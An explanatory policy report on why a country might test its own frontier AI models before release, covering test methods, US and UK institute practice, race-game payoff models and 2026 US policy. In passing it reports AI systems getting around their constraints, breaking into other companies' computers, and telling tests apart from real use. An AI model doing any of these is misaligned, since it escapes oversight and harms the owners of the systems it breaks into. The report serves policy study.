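# Testing a country's own frontier AI models before release as a policy of national self-interest

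## What testing a model before release means, and the claim made for it

A country that tests its own most capable AI models before release protects its own population from accidents and misuse, whatever a rival does. Several writers on American policy toward China have defended some version of this claim since 2024. It is unusual among claims about security between rivals because it does not depend on a treaty or on either government believing the other.

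Sheehan (2026) states the claim most clearly, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Sheehan, who studies China's AI sector at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, calls the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country keeps building AI and also reduces its risks, because its own national security requires it, "regardless of what the other does". Sheehan is describing safety measures in general. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, apply the idea to testing, and rule out an arrangement in which one side tests its models only because the other agreed to do the same. Wilson (2024) makes an earlier version of the argument in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, starting from domestic concerns. Anyone who cares about public safety, Wilson argues, should want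 experts to vet the most powerful models before the public gets them. Wilson discusses China mainly because opponents cite it as a reason not to vet them.

### What testers test, and how

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer chemistry questions, whereas a narrow system might only play chess. A frontier model of 2024 is ordinary now, so somebody needs to keep updating which models a testing policy covers.

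Pre-deployment evaluation, or pre-release testing, means testing a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards before its maker releases it. Wilson lists the main techniques:

- Automated benchmarking. Testers run a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the model's answers. This is easy to repeat, but a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top.
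- Human uplift studies. One group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without, perhaps with only an internet search. The gap between them measures what the model adds.
- Red-teaming. Experts act as attackers or careless users to find failures. They can change their approach as they learn how the model reacts, which a fixed benchmark cannot do.

None of these tests can show that a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, warns that a red team which finds no problems has not shown that the risk is low. The result depends on who sits on the team, how many rounds of attack they try and what tools the model can use.

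Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, add filters that screen inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts so they can block abusers. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets past these measures. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each question.

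Testers therefore have two separate things to find out: what the model can do with its safeguards off, and how hard it is to get past them when they are on. A refusal can hide an ability. For that reason developers often hand American government testers versions with reduced or absent safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the US standards agency, and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its AI testing arm.)

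A model's weights are the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its output. Most leading American companies keep theirs on their own servers, where they can correct a fault or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it after release, so testing it beforehand matters more. But a user with some skill can retrain it until it no longer refuses anything, so the copies people run may lack the safeguards that passed the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability.

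Testing a model protects people only if someone acts on the result by strengthening safeguards, restricting access or delaying the release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

MacCarthy and Schonander recount a more drastic case from 2026. On April 7 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave access to a group of organisations so that they could harden their own systems. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. The claim that testing protects the population depends on someone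 acting on what the tests find, as Anthropic did. Wilson pointed out in 2024 that nothing stopped an American company from testing a model, finding it unsafe and releasing it anyway.

### Accidents and misuse

An accident here means that a model does harm nobody asked for, while misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction but use the terms "malfunction" and "malicious use".

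In everyday accidents, a model invents a fact, writes defective code or gives bad advice, and someone relies on it. MacCarthy and Schonander worry about such errors reaching critical infrastructure. The most extreme accident is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The risk is greater with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, because a person has less chance to step in before the damage happens. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), point to incidents that year in which OpenAI's autonomous systems got around their constraints.

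People already misuse AI models for fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks. Government testing focuses mainly on the misuse that could harm the most people, which is attacks on essential computer systems and help with biological or chemical weapons.

The phrase "whatever a rival does" seems more accurate for accidents than for misuse. An accident has to come from a model that somebody is running, so where most people and firms use domestic models, testing those models covers most of the exposure. It doesn't cover all of it, since plenty of Americans run Chinese models too. In misuse, the attacker chooses the model. If the tested American model refuses, the attacker can try an open-weight model from another country, and the victims may still be American. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, treats the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as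 exposing the limits of safeguards that developers control.

Some harms fall outside both categories. Job losses and people's growing dependence on AI come from wide use of models that work as intended, and a pre-release test can do little about them. Wilson also sets aside harms specific to one industry, such as bias in hiring, as perhaps better handled when a firm puts the model to that use.

### Who does the testing

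The developer tests the model first. It has the fullest access and can change the model before anyone outside sees it, but it has a product to sell and is judging its own work.

A government institute can bring what a company lacks, above all secret knowledge of weapons and foreign attackers. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), works alongside the country's cybersecurity and defence science agencies and tests leading models before and after deployment, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

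The developer may also hire an outside body, such as a private evaluation firm. Bengio and colleagues note that outside red teams often struggle with limited access but can notice things that insiders miss. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) says frontier developers often report to government institutes voluntarily and also work with private evaluators. So when people speak of a country testing its models, they usually mean a mix of these arrangements, in which companies do much of the testing and decide how much others see.

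Sheehan describes a mandatory system of registration and testing in China, which regulators first built to control what AI systems created and spread online. A test of whether a chatbot follows censorship rules doesn't measure whether it can help someone design a pathogen, so knowing that a country tests its models is of little use without knowing what it tests for.

### Why the claim matters between the United States and China

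Each government fears that slowing down would give the other the advantage. Zhang and Du call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to race even though both might prefer a slower pace. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed the American fear on September 8, 2026, in remarks that the Center for American Progress quotes: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

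Promises to hold back have a poor record when the other side can cheat. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives two examples in *AI Dialogue with China*, which it published before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited the tonnage of their battleships. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history while other countries complied. R Street expects AI agreements to fail too, because inspectors have nothing like tonnage to measure.

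One response is to make cheating easier to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) assumes that states may cooperate only if they can check each other's compliance. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Brundage and Werner propose a US–China deal that each side could verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Such a deal would take long negotiation between governments that distrust each other.

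Testing its own models is supposed to benefit a country even if its rivals don't test theirs. If British testers find a dangerous flaw in a British model, the discovery is useful to Britain even if China tests nothing. Limits on battleships were different, because Britain became weaker if it stopped building them while Japan continued. MacCarthy and Schonander offer a precedent from 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. On their reading, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each had its own reasons for the policy and would have kept to it alone. The comparison slightly overstates the case for testing, because testing may delay a commercial product, while keeping a human in charge of nuclear launch does not.

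Even R Street, which advises holding talks but signing nothing, does not object to voluntary norms that leave American development unconstrained. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, and much of it is about whether testing counts as a constraint.

There is also suspicion on the Chinese side. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks, but objects that talk of risk is also used to justify shutting out a competitor. A government that tests only to protect itself may still appear to the other country to be writing rules that suit its own companies.

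### A short timeline

- November 2023: Britain founds its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.
- November 2023: The US Commerce Department announces a US AI Safety Institute.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more join later, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.
- December 2024: Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, sign AI Safety Commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the Seoul ones.
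- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames its institute CAISI.
- May 2026: CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2026: President Trump signs the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order for a voluntary framework of early government access to frontier models.

The American and British governments took these steps without waiting for China to act, which fits the idea that testing serves a country's own interest but does not show that the interest is steady. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* describes an administration that spent much of a year dismantling its predecessor's safety arrangements, then rebuilt a version of early testing under national security pressure.

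### What the argument turns on

How much testing reduces harm at home depends on what the tests catch and on what companies and officials do with the findings. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that reliable pre-release testing had become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

The benefit of testing American models may depend on whether China tests its own. Castro (2025), in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*, argues that failures such as automated cyberattacks or help with biological weapons cross borders, so neither country can manage them alone. An untested Chinese model could add new dangers for Americans without reducing the benefit of American testing. It could also make that testing less useful by giving attackers a substitute for the tested American model.

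Technology lobbyists have told Congress that strict safety rules would give away America's lead to China. Wilson replies that testing costs a trivial amount compared with training a model. But testing can also delay a release, depending on how long the tests take and whether the release has to wait for them.

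## The payoff argument: when testing pays whatever the rival does

The claim that testing pays whatever a rival does rests on a short sum. Take a country that is about to release a frontier model, and write:

- *h* for the harm it can expect at home from its own models if nobody tests them
- *e* for the share of that harm that disappears when testers find faults and the developer fixes them
- *s* for the harm it can expect at home from the rival's models
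- *c* for the direct cost of the tests, mostly staff and computing power
- *d* for the delay to the release, in months
- *v* for the value the country loses with each month of delay

If the country skips the tests, it bears h + s. If it tests, it bears (1 − e) × h + s, and pays c + d × v on top. Subtracting one from the other, testing pays when

e × h > c + d × v

The harm from the rival's models, s, is the same whether or not a country tests its own, so it cancels out of the comparison. Chinese models may do Americans a little damage or a great deal, but that damage doesn't affect whether the United States should test its own models. The whole argument, including Sheehan's "regardless of what the other does," depends on this cancellation.

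The share e depends on testers finding the fault, someone acting on the finding, and the fix working. If testers find the faults behind 60 per cent of the harm, developers act on three quarters of those, and their fixes remove two thirds of the harm concerned, e is only 0.30.

### How the rival comes back in

The cancellation treats e and v as fixed, and both may depend on what the rival does.

A month's delay may cost an American developer less if its Chinese competitor is also spending the month on tests. If the competitor releases at once, customers may sign up with it and stay, so v is higher. But v could instead be lower if buyers avoid the competitor because they distrust untested models.

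Misuse complicates e, because attackers blocked by a well-guarded American model can switch to the rival's. Strictly, this moves harm from h to s, but it is simpler to count it as a lower e. How many attackers switch is an empirical question.

In game theory, a choice is dominant if it leaves a player better off whatever the other player does. Testing is dominant only if the condition holds both for the values of e and v when the rival tests and for their values when it doesn't.

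In this example, which uses invented numbers in arbitrary units, h is 100, c is 1 and d is one month. A month's delay lowers the country's payoff by 10 if the rival tests and by 20 if it does not.

| | Rival tests | Rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing, c + d × v | 11 | 21 |
| Harm removed if e is 0.30 in both cases | 30 | 30 |
| Net gain | 19 | 9 |
| Harm removed if e drops to 0.15 when the rival does not test | 30 | 15 |
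| Net gain | 19 | −6 |

With e at 0.30 throughout, testing is the dominant strategy. The country gains less from testing when the rival skips its tests, but it still does better by testing. If e drops to 0.15, the country should test only if the rival does.

A drop of that size can happen even with good tests. Suppose accidents and misuse each account for half of the 100, and every attacker moves to the rival's untested models. The tests still remove 30 per cent of the 50 from accidents, or 15, but none of the 50 from misuse.

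Delay matters as much as e. Even with e at 0.15 and a rival that tests nothing, testing would benefit the country if it held up the release by less than 0.7 of a month, or about three weeks. Tests that run while the developer is still finishing the model might not delay the release at all, and then the gain of 15 only has to exceed a direct cost of 1.

The two sides are arguing about different variables. When Treasury Secretary Bessent says that America can't pause because China won't, he is in effect claiming that v is very large. Wilson's reply that testing costs a trivial amount compared with training is a claim about c, so both can be right.

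*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, names the possible situations. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is how Zhang and Du see the AI race, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't. In a Harmony game, each side prefers to cooperate even if the other won't.

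The claim is that testing is a Harmony game, in which each country does better by testing whatever the other does. The example with e at 0.30 fits this description if the rival faces similar numbers. If e drops to 0.15, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, which has two stable outcomes: both countries test, or neither does. Knowing what the other country intends then matters a lot, so a pledge would be more useful.

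### How much testing pays, and for whom

Showing that some testing pays doesn't show how much. The first week of tests will probably catch the most obvious faults, and later weeks will catch fewer. Suppose the month of testing in the example removes harm at the following rate, again with invented numbers:

| Week of testing | Harm removed at home | Cost of the week's delay if the rival tests | Cost of the week's delay if it does not |
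|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |

The country should test for all four weeks if its rival tests, but for only two if the rival doesn't, because the third week would then remove 4 units of harm and add a loss of 5. It gains 12 by stopping after two weeks, compared with 9 for the full month. So testing can be a dominant choice even though the best amount depends on the rival. A government could truthfully say that it will always test, and still cut its tests short when a competitor speeds up.

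There is a further shortfall because h counts only harm at home. Faulty American models also hurt people in other countries, and an American government that looks after only Americans doesn't count that harm. Suppose each unit of harm that testing prevents at home comes with another prevented abroad. The third week of testing is then worth 8 to the world and the fourth is worth 6, both more than the 5 that each week costs the country, but the self-interested country still stops after two weeks. The cost to the world is probably below 5, since some of the business the country loses by delay goes to its rival.

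How well national self-interest guides testing depends on how far the harm from AI accidents spreads. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) judges that AI incidents so far have done fairly modest harm, mostly to the people or organisations that caused them. If that continues, a country acting in its own interest will do fairly close to the right amount of testing. In Jackson's worse scenarios, damage spreads between firms and across borders, and other countries' accidents hit a country repeatedly. A country that counts only the harm to itself leaves out the most in these scenarios.

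Jackson also gives a reason to doubt large values of v. A country that gets to advanced AI first starts benefiting sooner, but it also starts suffering accidents and disruption sooner, and its long-run gain is the benefits minus the costs of those harms. In one illustration, a runner-up starts later but has 5 per cent lower costs from AI incidents, and eventually overtakes the winner. Jackson made up the figures to show the mechanism, and held each side's costs constant. Jackson's proposals are also more about how a country deploys AI and recovers from failures than about testing models before release. Still, they treat managing risk as a source of national advantage, which few arguments about the AI race do.

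Developers have the same problem as states on a smaller scale, because a company counts only the harm it suffers itself through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A country may therefore have an interest in testing that its companies don't share.

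### Models in which skipping safety pays

Most formal models of AI races lead to more pessimistic conclusions than the payoff calculation for testing. They differ from it in their assumptions about the disadvantages and benefits of caution.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody.

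A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, and it values that in proportion to its enmity. It also adds some risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

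safety = µ / (number of teams × enmity)

with 1 as the maximum. If µ is 1, enmity is 1 and there are two teams, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. With two teams and enmity of one half, it is zero.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, so the winner is more careful the larger its lead. With two hostile teams, this visibility raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. This is a problem for advocates of testing, because competitors can learn from published test results how capable a model is. Institutes may therefore have reason to publish their findings on safeguards more freely than their findings on capability.

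Much of the danger here comes from how much the winner takes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give away part of its winnings. If every firm pledges half to causes it values as much as its own profits, enmity in effect halves and a firm with a narrow lead doubles its safety level.

In a second family of models, players choose between SAFE and UNSAFE in every round. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives the following payoffs for one round, where each entry is what the row player receives.

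| | Other player is SAFE | Other player is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | b/2 − c | b/(k + 1) − c |
| **UNSAFE** | k × b/(k + 1) | b/2 |

Here b is the income from that round's AI products, which the players share in proportion to their speed. SAFE players move at speed 1 and pay a cost, c. UNSAFE players pay nothing and move at speed k, which is greater than 1. With b at 4, c at 1 and k at 1.5, the top row (SAFE) is 1 and 0.6, and the bottom row (UNSAFE) is 2.4 and 2. UNSAFE has the higher payoff in both columns, so within a single round skipping safety is the dominant choice, which is the opposite of the claim that testing pays whatever the rival does.

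The full game adds a large prize for finishing first and a risk of disaster. A player who is always UNSAFE loses everything with probability p. In the earlier paper that introduced the model, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, work out what follows when the prize is much bigger than the income along the way:

- Two SAFE players split the prize. Two UNSAFE players reach it k times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off safe when p is above 1 − 1/k.
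- When a SAFE player meets an UNSAFE one, the UNSAFE player reaches the prize first and the SAFE player gets none of it. If players imitate whoever is doing well, safe behaviour wins out only when p is above 1 − 1/(3k).

When k is 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. A 60 per cent chance of disaster from ignoring safety falls between them, so everyone would be better off if the players acted safely, but the players end up ignoring safety.

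The result depends on the race being short. If the race is very long and the risk is still 60 per cent, the income from each round outweighs the distant prize, and safe strategies prevail.

It also depends on customers not minding an unsafe product. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which customers may find out that a player ignored safety and refuse its product for that round. Putting a 60 per cent chance of discovery into its formulas, with the other numbers as before, gives SAFE 1 against 0.96 for UNSAFE when the other player is SAFE, and 2.04 against 1.28 when the other player is UNSAFE. SAFE is now dominant within the round, though this leaves out the final prize. If customers behave like that, a rival's decision not to test lowers v.

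Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, apply the same kind of reasoning to two countries. Each either proceeds at a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. A country that holds back while the other accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a catastrophic cost, C. Accelerating is dominant when

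(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > C

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16, so both countries accelerate unless they value the loss from a catastrophe at more than 16. If they do, they face a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Neither country wants to hold back alone in either case.

The reason is that both countries suffer the shared loss C once the rival has accelerated, so holding back saves nothing. In the testing sum, a country's own tests prevent harm from its own models even if the rival has tested nothing. Most of the disagreement between the race models and the case for testing comes from this difference in assumptions. The testing sum looks right for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or an agent that wrecks a company's records. It looks much weaker for a single AI system that escapes control and threatens everyone,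 because one country's tests can't prevent a catastrophe caused by another country's model.

Some writers think even the race for the most powerful systems is less of a trap than it appears. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to provoke war between great powers or end in loss of control. It concludes that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts numbers on this idea. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10 per cent chance of losing control is enough to turn the race into a Stag Hunt. In a comment, the post's author adds that a Harmony game becomes possible if the loser's AI could also cause the catastrophe,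 because a country that holds back then removes a danger it would have created itself, as in the testing calculation.

### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing can be in a country's interest even if its rival races. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe, C, can be many times that.

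They calculate how large C has to be before a country pauses alongside a pausing rival, and how large before it pauses while the rival races. For the lone pause the threshold is

C = [qW / (1 − q)] × (exp[(1 − q)/σ] − 1) × L − 1

where q is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), W is the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, σ is the uncertainty about the technology, and L is the country's chance of losing if both countries make the same choice.

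Suppose two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). According to the formulas, a country whose rival pauses should pause too if it thinks catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. If the rival races, that threshold rises to about 8.9. A country that puts the ratio at five should therefore do whatever its rival does, while one that puts it at ten should pause regardless. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold for pausing while the rival races to about 2.2, because neither country can then be sure that racing would win.

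Restraint is much harder to justify for a country that is behind. If one country has a small lead (0.1 on the model's scale, with low uncertainty), it should pause alone once C passes about 4.3, while the country behind it should do so only once C passes 13.4.

A pause sets a country back far more than a round of tests does. Roussel and colleagues consider only racing and pausing, but mention a third option for later work, in which a state gives more attention to safety while it keeps building. Pre-release testing is an option of that kind. It delays release by weeks, so a much smaller harm should be enough to justify it, provided the tests reduce that harm.

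They also concede that states aren't single players. An American government faces an election every four years, and short-term politics may conflict with what would be rational for the country in the long run. This applies to testing too. Voters notice when a product is late but not when testing prevents an accident, so officials may give h less weight than it deserves.

### What people do when they fall behind

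The models assume that players calculate their payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paid people to play the SAFE/UNSAFE game online. They recruited 471 participants and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half steps. Each round had the same payoffs as the example above (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2). After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

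Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out that player's earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the proportion of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they didn't. People's appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played either. The difference between the 10 per cent group and the other two was statistically significant, but the researchers added that group after seeing how people behaved.

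The opponent's moves did predict behaviour. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80 per cent higher after an Unsafe move by the opponent.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out how each player had opened the game (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. These findings all came from exploratory analysis after the original predictions had failed, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading them as causal.

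This is weak evidence about how governments would behave. The participants, 44 per cent of them South African, were individuals playing for a few pounds, with no advisers, voters or public to protect. More importantly for the case for testing, Unsafe was the better choice in every round of the game. A losing player also faced no risk, however recklessly they had played, but a country whose untested model fails suffers the harm whether or not it is ahead.

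The experiment therefore can't show whether countries would abandon tests that benefit them whatever the rival does. But it suggests how such a policy might fail, since people responded more to what their opponent had just done than to a rise in their own risk from 60 to 90 per cent. To test this more directly, researchers could give Safe the higher payoff whatever the opponent chose and see whether players still copied a reckless opponent.

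## How the American and British institutes test, and who makes companies take part

Companies own the frontier models, and the American and British institutes both depend on those companies agreeing to hand them over. The payoff calculation leaves this out and treats testing as the country's decision alone.

The US institute, CAISI, launched its first testing partnerships, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. Both continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST said at the time that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to its trends report factsheet. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because CAISI counts evaluations, UK AISI counts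 models, and one model can go through several evaluations.

### One model's route through a government test

Suppose an American company plans to release a new model in a month or two. A test by CAISI would go roughly as follows.

1. Agreement. The company signs a memorandum of understanding that allows tests before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. CAISI can't make it sign. The May 2026 announcement doesn't mention Meta or Nvidia, though both develop frontier models too.
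2. Handover. Companies frequently supply the version with reduced or absent safeguards that testers need, but CAISI has no power to insist. Timing is a problem as well. An early version leaves more time for repairs, but the company will go on changing it, and the results may not hold for the model it finally releases.
3. Choice of risks. CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and weapons, and leaves most everyday errors to the company.
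4. Measuring abilities. To test hacking, for example, testers can give the model a piece of software and see whether it finds a flaw and writes a working attack. They need to give it the tools and the repeated attempts that a determined attacker would, or they will underestimate it.
5. Attacking the safeguards. Testers then work on a version with its normal safeguards and try to get past them. They make faster progress if the company explains how its filters work, which it can decline to do.
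6. Classified work. Some questions about weapons are too sensitive to put to a model on an ordinary computer, so testers can move to a classified setting. Specialists from other agencies can join in, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. A company engineer without a security clearance may learn that the model failed but not what it was asked.
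7. Findings and repairs. CAISI tells the company what it found. The company may retrain the model, tighten its filters, limit who gets access or release the model as it is. NIST describes the result as "voluntary product improvements".

How much harm testing prevents depends on finding faults, acting on them and fixing them successfully. CAISI has a good deal of influence over finding faults, but almost none over whether anyone acts on them or whether the fixes work.

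UK AISI works in much the same way and has no more power to compel companies to take part. It gives developers its findings so they can fix problems, and its trends report describes how abilities and safeguards are changing across the models it has tested. Publishing these general trends lets outsiders follow the technology without revealing a particular model's weaknesses to attackers.

### Why a company tests less than its country would want

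A company that avoids a government test may be acting in its own interest. In the worked example from the payoff argument, a month of testing prevents 30 units of harm at home and costs 11 if the rival tests too, so the country gains 19. If the company bears a tenth of the harm but the whole cost, testing saves it 3 units and costs it 11. Testing would benefit the company only if it bore more than 37 per cent of the harm, or more than 70 per cent if the rival skipped its tests.

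Free tests by a government institute barely change this, because the tests account for only 1 of the 11 and the delay accounts for the rest. The delay probably costs the company more than it costs the country. If OpenAI releases a model a month late and its customers switch to Google, OpenAI loses revenue that stays in the United States. A rule that binds every American developer removes much of that loss, so a company may sincerely support a testing requirement that it would be reluctant to adopt alone.

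Companies take part without a legal requirement, which suggests that the example is too pessimistic about them. In June 2026 OpenAI even called for CAISI to be strengthened, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* mentions. Companies get access to expertise they can't hire, early warning of embarrassing failures and some goodwill from a government that is also a large customer. But signing an agreement is easy compared with dealing with an expensive problem that testers find a week before a launch.

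One way to narrow the gap is to require disclosure. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers public bodies to check what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this division of labour because the companies hold much of the technical expertise. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Disclosure laws make it harder for a company to neglect testing unnoticed, though they don't give government testers access to unreleased models.

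### Washington's turn in 2026

CAISI kept testing models under Trump, although observers expected at the start of his second term that it would move from AI safety towards speeding AI up. It published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out as CAISI's director after four days, and Chris Fall took over shortly before the May 2026 agreements.

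By then Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials. On June 2 President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models. The White House order has three main parts that bear on testing:

- Several departments are to build a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
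- A developer can choose to let officials examine a covered model first, for as long as 30 days, before any other "trusted partners" receive it.
- The government and the developer together choose the partners who get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The order also rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing.

This scheme is narrower than CAISI's testing. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. It also moves authority from a civilian agency to national security officials. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that an earlier draft gave the Commerce Secretary no consulting role.

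A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the story names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing its results inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

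The administration finished the details of its voluntary testing framework in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own AI systems had broken into other companies' computers (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House then briefed a small group of firms and told them it would not publish the framework. Some of those firms had already helped shape it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent joint comments on a draft and won an assurance that the government would not interfere when they compare versions of a model during development (Campus Technology, 2026, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*).

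Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from leaks to Axios, reported in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During government review, a model stays in a high-security environment with limited staff access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to public release, which makes the tested model more likely to resemble the one people will use but leaves less time to fix problems.

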